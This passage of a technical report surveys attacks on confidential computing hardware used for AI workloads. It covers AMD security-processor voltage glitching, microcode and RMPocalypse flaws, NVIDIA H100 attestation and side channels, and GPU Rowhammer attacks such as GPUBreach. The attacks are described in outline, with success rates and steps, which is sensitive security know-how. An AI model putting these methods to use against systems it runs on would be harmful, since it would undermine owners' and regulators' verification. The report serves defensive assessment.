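Other researchers are trying variations. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which binds attestation to the current connection without changes to existing applications, and tests it on confidential VMs from the chip maker Hygon. *PRA-TLS* (2026) checks for a relay by testing whether two TEE programs are on the same machine. One program encrypts the random number sent by the verifying party with a key that only TEEs on that machine can derive, and the other tries to decrypt it.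 If an attacker has sent the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

These designs are new and need outside testing. They don't help against a stolen PCK, since whoever holds the key can forge a quote containing whatever value the connection requires. The table shows which remedy works against which attack.

| Remedy | Key stolen from an unknown machine | Key stolen by an approved machine's owner | Relayed connection |
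| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revocation | Only after discovery | Only after discovery | No |
| List of known chips | Yes | Limits it to that machine | No |
| Operator's proof of location | Yes | No, if the owner is the operator | Partly |
| Tighter binding to the connection | No | No | Yes, if the design holds |

A list of processors doesn't cover GPUs, so the borrowed GPU report needs a further remedy. Inspectors could record which GPUs sit in which server and reject any other pairing. But even the right GPU offers little protection if the Intel or AMD processor's report on the VM is false, since the GPU has to return its results to whatever software controls it.

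## Flaws in the security processors that hold the keys

TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation keys, because AMD keeps them inside its security processor, which has its own memory that the interposer can't read. But this design makes almost all of the system's security depend on that one processor. Since 2021, researchers have taken over the security processor with a brief drop in voltage, found a flaw in how AMD's main processor cores check updates, and broken SEV-SNP while the security processor was still setting it up.

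### From power-on to a signed report

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, describe what AMD's security processor does when a server starts. In outline:

1. The processor runs start-up code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after AMD makes the chip. This code is the root of trust.
2. The start-up code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard. The machine's owner can rewrite the flash chip, so the code hashes the key and compares the result with a hash stored in the ROM.
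3. With that key, the code checks AMD's signature on a small operating system, which then loads and checks the SEV firmware.
4. The processor derives its attestation key from a secret burned into the chip and, on newer models, from the firmware's version numbers.
5. When the hypervisor asks for SEV-SNP, the firmware checks the machine's configuration and sets up the ownership table. It also manages the memory encryption keys of the protected VMs.
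6. The firmware signs attestation reports when VMs request them.

Other makers' security processors work similarly. Each stage relies on the ones before it, so an attacker who gets the start-up code to accept a false key can supply the rest of the software. The attacker's firmware can then decrypt the hospital's VM and still sign a report that everything is in order. The VM has no defence, because its information about the machine comes from that same processor.

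AMD can replace faulty firmware, but it can't rewrite the ROM or the burned-in secret of a chip that has left the factory. It can sometimes work around a ROM flaw with software that loads later, but this doesn't help if the attacker takes over before that software runs.

### A voltage drop at the right moment

A chip computes reliably only within a certain range of voltages. A very short drop in voltage can make it skip an instruction or get a calculation wrong. Causing such errors on purpose is called fault injection. Buhren and Krachenfels timed the drop to hit during the check on the public key. When this worked, the security processor accepted their own key and then ran their software. The attack didn't require a bug in AMD's code.

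With the best settings, about one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded, but a failure required only a restart, and the equipment could try again every three seconds. Success took an average of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV, and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, the newest at the time. The equipment cost about $40 and fitted inside a server case. Another team had already used voltage faults against Intel's SGX enclaves, so the problem isn't limited to AMD.

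The researchers extracted the start-up code and the secrets used to derive the attestation keys on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. As proof, they signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone can check against AMD's public keys. On a Zen 2 server, they also installed altered firmware that ignored a VM owner's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt the VM's memory. They describe the same attack for SEV-SNP but demonstrated it only on the older SEV. Changing the firmware doesn't change the VM's fingerprint, so the hospital's checks would still succeed.

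Stealing the secrets is the more serious result because an attacker can then sign false reports about machines they have never accessed, as with a stolen Intel PCK.

AMD had tried to limit this kind of damage. In 2019, researchers had used firmware bugs on Zen 1 to extract attestation keys, and a firmware update couldn't undo the theft because AMD had no way to revoke a key. For SEV-SNP, AMD therefore tied the key to the firmware version. Put simply, the chip starts from a secret *s*₂₅₅ and computes the secret for version *v* by applying a hash function *H* repeatedly:

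s_v = H(H(…H(s₂₅₅)…)), with H applied 255 − v times.

Suppose version 23 has a flaw and version 24 fixes it. Then *s*₂₃ = *H*(*s*₂₄). A thief who exploited version 23 has *s*₂₃, but would have to run the hash function backwards to get *s*₂₄, which is not feasible. The hospital can demand version 24 and ignore the stolen key. (The actual scheme repeats this for eight version numbers in turn.)

This defends well against firmware bugs, but it fails against someone who controls the processor before the firmware loads. Buhren and Krachenfels obtained secrets from the top of the chain on Zen 3 and could use them to calculate a valid key for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

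The researchers concluded that AMD could not easily fix the problem on existing chips, and that relying parties should consider SEV's attestation broken on all three generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave them no official statement. A relying party can only refuse chips from these generations, or accept them in places where it trusts whoever has access to the hardware.

The study did not cover Zen 4 or Zen 5. Academic researchers have since reported another way to run their own code on the security processor, again with physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). AMD called this outside its threat model but released mitigations for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, which it did not do for Battering RAM. The bulletin doesn't explain the attack, so it is unclear how closely the attack resembles the one from 2021. A bit in the platform information shows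 whether a machine has the mitigation. On Zen 3 the update left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a relying party that checked only that number could not tell whether a machine was patched.

### False updates for the processor cores

CVE-2024-56161, which Google reported, was also in ROM code that checks signatures, but in the main processor cores rather than the security processor. This code decides whether to accept new microcode. According to AMD, it verified signatures improperly, so an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of a protected VM. The host always has these rights, so it could carry out the attack without opening the machine.

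Microcode enforces part of SEV-SNP. For example, when the hypervisor tries to change the ownership table, microcode checks whether the change is allowed. Someone who can rewrite the microcode may therefore be able to change the rules it enforces.

Five Google researchers reported the flaw on September 25, 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), AMD fixed it on December 17, but the public announcement was delayed until February 3, 2025, to give customers time to update. The list of affected processors initially covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025.

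AMD could not change the ROM, so it issued new microcode that helps prevent an attacker from loading a malicious version. Some machines also needed new SEV firmware before an attestation report could show that they had the fix. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, a relying party can check for the fix by requiring a minimum firmware version. Zen 1 and Zen 2 don't support SEV-SNP, so their owners can install the update but can't use an SEV-SNP report to prove they did.

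### RMPocalypse

SEV-SNP's ownership table has a 16-byte entry for each page of memory, so on a server with 4 TB of memory it takes up 16 GB. That is too much to keep on the chip, so AMD puts the table in ordinary memory and uses some of its entries to protect the pages that hold it. This works once the table is complete, but while the security processor is filling it in, something else has to keep the hypervisor out of those pages.

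In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found a gap in AMD's temporary protection. During set-up, the security processor puts a barrier at the memory controller that discards the hypervisor's writes to the table, but the barrier does not cover the cores' caches. A hostile hypervisor could leave an altered piece of the table in a cache while the barrier was up, then let it pass into memory after the security processor removed the barrier. The permanent checks did not stop this because they examine a write before it enters the cache, and the altered data was already there.

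The researchers needed to change only one entry, because they chose one that protected the table itself and could then rewrite the others. They confirmed the flaw on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, and carried out the full attack on a Zen 5 processor with the latest firmware. In about 14 milliseconds, and with a calculated success rate of 99.9999%, they could switch on debugging in a VM that had already passed attestation. They could then read and change its memory. They also gave a backdoored VM the fingerprint of a legitimate one, as the BadRAM researchers had done, but without touching the hardware.

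The set-up firmware also instructs the cores to block writes to the table. Schlüter and Shinde could not establish why this block failed, because AMD has published the source code of its SEV firmware but not of the security processor's operating system. The published code was for Zen 4 and almost two years old, and AMD had updated the firmware 19 times since. They proposed either moving the temporary barrier to the cores, where the permanent checks are, or emptying the caches before lifting it.

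The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in February 2025, and AMD published its bulletin in October. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10 and described the result as a potential loss of memory integrity. That understates the published attack, which exposed everything in the VM's memory. The fix is a firmware update for all three generations.

AMD's own staff found a similar flaw that let a privileged attacker write to the ownership table during set-up, also on Zen 3 to Zen 5 (AMD, 2026). The two flaws suggest that testers should spend as much time on a TEE's start-up as on the finished state that white papers describe.

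### How to recognise a patched machine

An attestation report from an SEV-SNP machine includes a security version number for the SEV firmware. The next table shows the lowest number that indicates each fix. The figures for RMPocalypse come from Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a server maker's summary of AMD's bulletin. ETH Zurich researchers found the flaw in the last row, a missing check in the security processor's firmware that let an administrator redirect some memory traffic. Its figures come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026).

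| Flaw and date of disclosure | Zen 3 | Zen 4 | Zen 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microcode signatures, February 2025 | 24 | 23 | AMD lists only a firmware release |
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | 27 | 27 | 4 |
| Memory routing, April 2026 | 29 | 28 | 5 |

The hospital would have to keep raising its minimum. If it had settled on 27 for Zen 3 machines after RMPocalypse and left it there, then from April 2026 it would have been accepting machines with a publicly known flaw. For the routing flaw, AMD also lists a separate "mitigation bit" on Zen 3, so checking a single number isn't always enough.

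These version numbers are only as trustworthy as the key that signs them. On Zen 3, someone who has carried out the 2021 attack can calculate the key for version 29 and use it to sign a report listing that version, whatever the machine is running. Updates therefore protect the hospital from a rogue administrator who works through software, but they give a regulator little assurance about a company that owns its Zen 3 servers and has had physical access to one for a few hours.

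### Lessons for any security processor

NVIDIA's GPUs divide this work among small processors named FSP, GSP and SEC2. Speakers at a conference in September 2026 reported removing firmware-imposed limits from a restricted A100-class card. That card belongs to an older NVIDIA generation that lacks confidential computing.

AMD's experience suggests that the start-up code in any chip of this kind needs the most thorough testing, and before manufacture, because a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip. That testing has to cover faults as well as bugs. Buhren and Krachenfels recommend code that repeats important checks, confirms that loops finished properly, and represents "valid" and "invalid" by values that differ in many bits, so that a single error can't turn one into the other. These measures slow the code somewhat, but start-up code runs only briefly. Simulators can help to test such code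 before any chip exists.

Hardware can also help. Smartcards commonly contain sensors that detect voltage drops, and a 2020 NVIDIA patent describes circuits on separate power supplies that monitor one another. Buhren and Krachenfels consider this promising but warn that some drops might escape detection, and attackers can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses. The patent doesn't show that NVIDIA put the circuit into a product, so someone would have to test the finished chip.

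Test keys should never work on production chips. Engineers need chips that run unfinished firmware and allow debugging, and many people tend to handle the keys for these. If a chip on sale still accepts a test key, its security depends on everyone with a copy keeping it secret. Debugging interfaces carry a similar risk. In February 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw that could let a privileged attacker enable one. It fixed the flaw on Zen 3 but planned no fix for Zen 1 and Zen 2, reasoning that these don't support SEV-SNP and that the attacker would gain no access beyond what the attack already required.

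Production keys used for different purposes should also be separate. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, AMD used the same root key to authenticate attestation keys and to sign the SEV firmware, so stealing that key from AMD would have compromised both. On Zen 3, AMD gave the SEV firmware its own signing key.

AMD's signature on old firmware stays valid, so an attacker who can reinstall a flawed version can exploit it again. AMD's versioned keys let a relying party detect this but don't prevent it. AMD has also had to fix a flaw that let a privileged attacker undo a lock and downgrade the firmware. A stricter design would keep a counter in the chip that can only go up and refuse to start any older firmware, but an operator then couldn't go back to an earlier version if an update caused trouble.

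The hardest part is replacing a key after a theft. Deriving a new key from the firmware's version number helps only if the thief exploited a flaw in the firmware rather than in a layer beneath it. Buhren and Krachenfels propose deriving each key from a hash of the firmware instead. An attacker who loaded false firmware would then get only the false firmware's key, which no relying party would accept. This looks like a clear improvement for chips that have to resist attacks by their owners, although every harmless update would also change the key, and relying parties would have to keep track of the changes.

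Even that design assumes that the start-up code computes the hash correctly and doesn't leak the burned-in secret. If an attacker gets the secret, the only complete remedy is a new chip. A cloud company can replace a few servers, but a regulator whose checks relied on one generation of GPUs might find the same flaw in hundreds of thousands of them. It would need to decide in advance which reports to stop accepting and how to check the companies using those GPUs until they had new hardware.

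## How NVIDIA's confidential GPU works and what outsiders could check

AMD has published the source code of its SEV firmware, but NVIDIA keeps its GPU firmware secret and describes the GPUs' confidential mode only in outline. Outsiders have to work out how it operates. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, did this for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They found unprotected information around the encryption that protects users' data, but didn't break the encryption itself. They couldn't follow most of that data because it passes through closed software.

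### One job from start to finish

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to summarise its patient records and rents an H100 for the job. The GPU can only compute on readable data, so the records have to get from the VM's protected memory to the GPU's. Between the two lies PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on cards, and a hostile host can watch and alter everything that crosses it. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper from NVIDIA, describes the route that the data takes:

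1. NVIDIA's software inside the VM encrypts the records and the model's weights. It puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", a piece of shared memory that both the GPU and the host can read.
2. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
3. The GPU runs the model on the readable data.
4. The GPU encrypts the summary and puts it in the bounce buffer, where the VM collects and decrypts it.

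During step 3, once one of the GPU's computing units has used the protected region, the hardware also stops it from reading or writing any memory outside that region.

The encryption on the PCIe link is stronger than the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's servers. For message number *i*, the sender computes

(C, t) = Enc(K, i, P),

where *K* is a secret key, *P* is the readable data, *C* is the ciphertext and *t* is a tag that reveals tampering. Because *i* changes every time, the same record produces different ciphertext whenever the VM sends it. The receiver keeps its own count of the messages, so if the host sends an old message again, the receiver uses the wrong *i* for it and the tag doesn't match. The link therefore has the freshness that server memory lacks, and nobody can compile a dictionary of its ciphertexts.

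*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory. That memory is still hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor. There is no socket for an interposer, and anyone who opens the package to probe inside is likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

The VM is the weaker point. It holds the records before they go to the GPU and the keys that protect them on the way, so an attacker who breaks into the VM doesn't need to attack the GPU. Nertney lists among NVIDIA's goals that interposers on PCIe and on a server's DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA's encryption covers PCIe, but protecting the DDR memory depends on Intel and AMD, which both put interposers out of scope. TEE.fail has since used an interposer to read keys from DDR memory. A customer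 who read only NVIDIA's paper would expect a protection that Intel and AMD do not promise.

### The engines and how they start

Four kinds of component inside the GPU do this work. The first three are small processors that run NVIDIA's firmware.

| Engine | Main jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the driver |
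| SEC2 | Sets up the protected region, checks signed commands and erases memory |
| Copy engines | Move bulk data, encrypting and decrypting it on the way |

Outsiders can't be sure of every entry. In a 2023 conference talk, NVIDIA said the FSP switches on confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but its patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is true for the hospital, which has to trust both anyway. But a tester checking whether the GPU resists the kind of voltage attack that broke AMD's security processor has to know which of the two handles the keys.

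The host chooses the mode through a setting stored on the card, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU erases its memory during that reset. Gu and colleagues then describe the following order, partly from watching the driver and partly from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum:

1. On servers that have one, a separate security chip made by Microchip checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own start-up code, which sits in ROM, checks it too.
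2. NVIDIA's driver in the VM places the GSP's firmware in unprotected memory and tells the FSP where to find it. The FSP copies the first part and checks NVIDIA's signature.
3. That first part loads and checks the rest, and the GSP starts.
4. The GSP starts SEC2. This happens entirely inside the chip, so the researchers couldn't observe it.

A hostile host can overwrite the firmware in step 2, but it can't produce NVIDIA's signature for the replacement. As with AMD's processor, the GPU's security then depends on whether the ROM code and the signature checks work under attack. The study covered a normal start and included no attempt to disturb it.

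Next, the driver and the GSP agree on a secret using the same kind of key exchange as a TLS connection, so the host can't work out the secret even though it carries the messages. They derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for the driver and one per direction for the user's programs.

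### The register firewall

On an ordinary GPU, the host can read the GPU's memory. It can also read and change the registers that hold the GPU's settings and status, which it reaches through a 16 MB window of addresses. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks the host's access to the memory and is supposed to hide most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues measured how much confidential mode hides by reading the whole window twice, once with the mode off and once with it on. Each pass took 4,194,304 reads of 4 bytes.

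| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Roughly 333,000 reads returned a value with confidential computing mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on. The firewall returns zero for both hidden registers and empty addresses, so an attacker can't map the hidden registers.

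This is good evidence that the firewall mostly works. The 1,042 remaining values are harder to judge because NVIDIA hasn't published a full description of its registers. The host needs some of them to manage the card, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each one does and why it has to stay visible. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which of them a host can still write to. A register that changes the GPU's behaviour would be more dangerous than one that reveals its temperature.

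### How the GPU proves what it is

Before the hospital's VM sends any records, it has to make sure that a genuine GPU in confidential mode is on the other end. NVIDIA's attestation works like this:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different private key into every H100. Nertney says that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one.
2. At each full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from a secret in the chip and from measurements of its firmware. It uses the factory key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
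3. The verifying software sends a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and 64 records, each with a hash of some part of its firmware or configuration.
4. The verifier checks the chain of certificates: NVIDIA root → GPU model → provisioner → device → attestation key → report. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.
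5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and for the GPU's start-up firmware, and compares them with the report. If they match, the VM can mark the GPU as ready for work.

Step 2 resembles the remedy that Buhren and Krachenfels proposed for AMD, since altered firmware should get a different attestation key. It doesn't help against someone who extracts the factory key, because they can use that key to certify any attestation key.

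NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, the revocation server and the reference values. A match with the reference values shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but not whether that firmware has flaws. A relying party has no independent assessment of the firmware to consult. The attestation report also doesn't show which server the GPU is attached to, which is how TEE.fail was able to borrow a GPU.

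Genuine GPUs can fail the check too. If a memory channel in a Hopper GPU is faulty, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable it, which changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA warned in an advisory that some older drivers don't recognise this repair and report a mismatch. A cloud customer can update the driver and try again, but a regulator would want to rule out such a repair before accusing a company of tampering.

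### What the host could see

Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a VM protected by SEV-SNP. They controlled both the VM and the host, so they could compare what the driver sent with what a hostile host would see. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced the OpenSSL library with one that logged every encryption call, and checked their conclusions against NVIDIA's patents. They found six paths by which data travels between the VM and the GPU.

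The first path carries the driver's commands to the GSP. The researchers logged the traffic and used NVIDIA's developer kit to decode 1,588 types of command. The commands are encrypted, but the host can read the information around them in shared memory, including where each queue is, which message comes next, and how many parts a message has. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by reading the memory from the hypervisor. They say the number of parts is enough to guess the type of a multi-part message with high accuracy.

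The host can also overwrite the markers each side uses to find the next message to read. Gu and colleagues think this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they don't describe a test in which it did. If the command channel counts its messages as Nertney describes for data transfers, the GSP should detect a repeated message, so this is worth testing.

SEC2 has a different gap. When it finishes a task, it writes a completion signal to shared memory for the driver, but the signal is unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt. The researchers don't know why NVIDIA designed it this way. One of SEC2's tasks is to erase GPU memory that a program no longer needs. The host can read the erase commands but can't change them without breaking their signatures. But it might be able to fake the completion signal, and the driver could then treat memory as empty while it still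 held patient records. The damage would probably be small, because the memory still belongs to the same VM and the GPU erases everything again before the next customer gets it.

SEC2 also helps set up the channels for a third kind of traffic, which moves data automatically between the VM's memory and the GPU's. The host could try to point SEC2 at a false list of commands, but SEC2 should reject them because the genuine commands are signed.

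The timing signal came from small memory transfers between the driver and the GSP. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of them over the life of one VM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that can time the transfers may be able to tell large ones from small ones. The researchers didn't use this to recover data. They also found that the host can see when the GPU logs a memory error, though not what the error was, and rated the risk as low because such errors are rare.

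The sixth path matters most to the hospital because CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, uses it to carry the patient records, the model's weights and the program. CUDA's main components are closed-source. The researchers saw it collect its keys from the driver and call OpenSSL's encryption functions, but they couldn't follow the data from there, and they call their account of how CUDA protects the data "reasoned speculation".

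The table separates the results by how firm they are.

| Path | What they showed | What they think possible | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the GSP | Host can read queue information | Skipping, repeating or reordering commands | How the GSP reacts to interference |
| Small transfers with the GSP | Large transfers take longer | Inferring size or activity | Whether this reveals anything useful |
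| Memory errors | Host can see when one occurs | Little | – |
| Automatic memory movement | SEC2's queue and signals are unprotected | Redirecting SEC2 to false commands | Whether the signature check always stops this |
| Memory erasure | Host can read commands; signals are unprotected | Faking completion | Why SEC2 can't encrypt |
| CUDA | It uses keys tied to SEC2 and the copy engines | – | How it protects data, programs and launch settings |

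A performance study fills in a little of the last row. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) counted OpenSSL decryption calls while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a GPU to a VM. The 17,505 calls covered 8.44 GiB, about as much as the GPU sent, which suggests that the bulk data is encrypted when it crosses the link. The result doesn't show how good the keys are or whether smaller items, such as launch settings, are encrypted. The test also used a newer GPU, the B200.

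These findings are less serious than the attacks on Intel and AMD. The researchers recovered no records, weights or keys, and the hospital has more reason to worry about its VM than its GPU. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". For a regulator, interference after attestation matters more than leaks, as it does with confidential VMs, so the command path to the GSP deserves the closest testing.

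Gu and colleagues trace the gaps to the age of NVIDIA's software. Much of it was written before confidential mode, when the host was trusted, and NVIDIA has had to secure each path separately while keeping old programs working. They recommend encrypting the queue information and making the timing less regular. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't include a response.

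### What Blackwell changes

The study examined one H100 at a time, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of GPUs. Hopper servers can assign eight GPUs to one VM in a mode called Protected PCIe. In this mode, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, which NVIDIA left unencrypted to improve performance. Someone who could tap those links could read whatever the GPUs send each other.

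Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while a job is running. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that a sophisticated attacker could collect traffic encrypted under one key and try to break the encryption. Getting new keys requires shutting down the VM and starting it again, which would be inconvenient during a months-long training run.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. A user in the same thread later confirmed a working system with eight B200s, and NVIDIA now lists encrypted NVLink for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. This support removes a limitation that Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025, at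 least within a single server.

It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the B100 does. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes mention memory encryption for only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the processor. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stays encrypted in the B200's memory, but their detailed list of what is encrypted covers only PCIe and NVLink traffic. A buyer who cares about physical attacks should ask NVIDIA about the exact model.

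Start-up duties seem to have moved as well. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, which the FSP does on Hopper. They couldn't confirm this inside the chip. If they are right, a regulator would learn little about Blackwell's start-up from a test of Hopper's, and each new generation would need its own test.

A larger change still to come, "trusted I/O", would encrypt the PCIe link in hardware and let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly. This would remove the need for the bounce buffer, and NVIDIA's programmers would no longer have to decide item by item what to encrypt, which is how some of the gaps on the H100 arose. But the VM would have to trust the GPU more. In Intel's version, the GPU becomes part of the VM's trusted computing base, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware might expose the VM's memory too. Gu and colleagues report that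 Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026, but that both Hopper and Blackwell still used the bounce buffer with NVIDIA's 590 driver.

Gu and colleagues discuss Blackwell only from documents and driver code. Asad and Grunseid ran a server with eight B200s, but they measured speed and state that they did not audit any security property. Confidential mode slowed language models by about 1–3% when they were well configured and by 30–40% with standard software settings. Training on all eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, almost entirely because of the encrypted traffic between them. NVIDIA's own tests on the B300 found slowdowns of 1–7.5% for a large language model. The figures agree fairly well, but Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so their test is not strictly independent.

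### NVIDIA's own assurance work

Nertney's white paper accompanied an early release of the confidential mode in July 2023 and advised customers to use only "representative data and code" until the full release. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the full release came in June 2024.

Nertney writes in general terms that a root of trust rests on code that can't change and on formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code behaves as specified. A relying party would need to know which code NVIDIA verified, which properties the proof covers, and whether the proof accounts for an attacker who disturbs the voltage.

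The white paper is more specific about closing side channels. In confidential mode, the H100 disables its performance counters. Such counters have helped attackers follow what a VM was doing on SEV-SNP and TDX. The H100 also disables a debugging interface and limits the server's management chips to basic information about the card's health. Developers can switch the counters back on in a special mode, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tool stopped recording GPU activity when they turned confidential mode on, which partly confirms the white paper's account.

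Nertney explains that NVIDIA has also encrypted its firmware since the T4, a GPU from before Hopper, so that attackers can't easily search it for vulnerabilities. This slows attackers, but it slows independent researchers just as much, and a state with a good laboratory may get past it anyway. Outsiders can read the source code of NVIDIA's kernel driver and local attestation verifier, but not the firmware that runs on the FSP, the GSP and SEC2.

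NVIDIA does publish security bulletins. One that NVIDIA issued on March 4, 2025, and rated as high severity, covers two flaws in servers with eight Hopper GPUs:

- An attacker with administrator access to the server's main management chip could take over a second management controller. An alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council gives this flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and lists data theft and tampering among the possible consequences.
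- A customer with access to a GPU could put it into a faulty state by writing to a place that should have been off limits. The US government's vulnerability database, in NVD's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail*, says that this could lead to denial of service.

The first is more relevant here, because a hostile host controls the main management chip from the start. If the H100 really cuts the management chips off from customers' data, as Nertney says, an attacker who takes over the second controller should learn nothing confidential. The flaw is a good reason for someone outside NVIDIA to test that claim.

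Firmware version 1.6.0 fixed both flaws, but an attacker might try to reinstall an older version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading servers from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. That may mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA advises against installing it. A relying party should find out which, because a hostile owner would ignore the advice.

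### Other accelerators

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's as the only accelerator TEE entering large-scale use. Academic designs came earlier, but closed hardware limited them. Graviton (2018), for example, proposed changes to the part of a GPU that processes commands, but could evaluate them only in emulation because the researchers couldn't modify NVIDIA's chips. Researchers have also built confidential computing into AI chips other than GPUs, including Graphcore's IPU. Gu and colleagues say such chips generally allow more freedom to customise the hardware.

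## Attacks on GPU memory and caches

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, and NVIDIA relies on the chip's package to keep probes out. But a program running on a GPU can corrupt memory without a probe. Since 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto have done this on several NVIDIA workstation cards, and by August 2026 they could take over the whole computer even with the error correction NVIDIA had recommended enabled. All the cards they compromised predate NVIDIA's confidential mode, and the attacks failed on the data-centre GPUs they tried.

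### How Rowhammer flips bits

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip must activate its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. Charge also leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it isn't allowed to write.

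Researchers have used Rowhammer against ordinary computers for more than a decade. GPUs seemed a harder target because their memory takes about four times as long to respond and NVIDIA doesn't disclose how addresses map to memory rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) worked out the mapping by timing memory accesses and made up for the slow responses by running many threads in parallel. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, the weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 activations of one row.

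The memory has a built-in defence that detects frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows at once, so the researchers used decoy rows to exceed that limit. They found eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested. The same method produced none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

### From a damaged model to control of the machine

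Eight flips may sound harmless, but one can ruin an AI model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number of the form

w = ±2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024),

where *e* has five bits and *m* has ten. Changing the top bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, sharing the GPU with the victim and steering its weights onto the weak cells. The accuracy of one model fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. Two of the four flips they tested landed in *m* instead and made almost no difference.

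*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacks the GPU's page tables, which are stored in the GPU's own memory. Flipping the right bit in a table entry makes it refer to a different page. If that page holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

On the A6000, the team used this access to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptographic software and to copy a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in a mathematics library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A regulator would worry most about the changed instruction, because a signed hash of the original software would still look correct.

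The attackers then moved from the GPU to the main processor. NVIDIA's driver trusts some of the data that the GPU sends it, and the attackers corrupted this data to gain full administrator rights on the host. The attack worked even with the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, switched on. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two other attacks from the same period, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that needed the IOMMU switched off, as it is by default on many machines.

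Google paid the GPUBreach team a bounty of $600. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

### GPUThor and error correction

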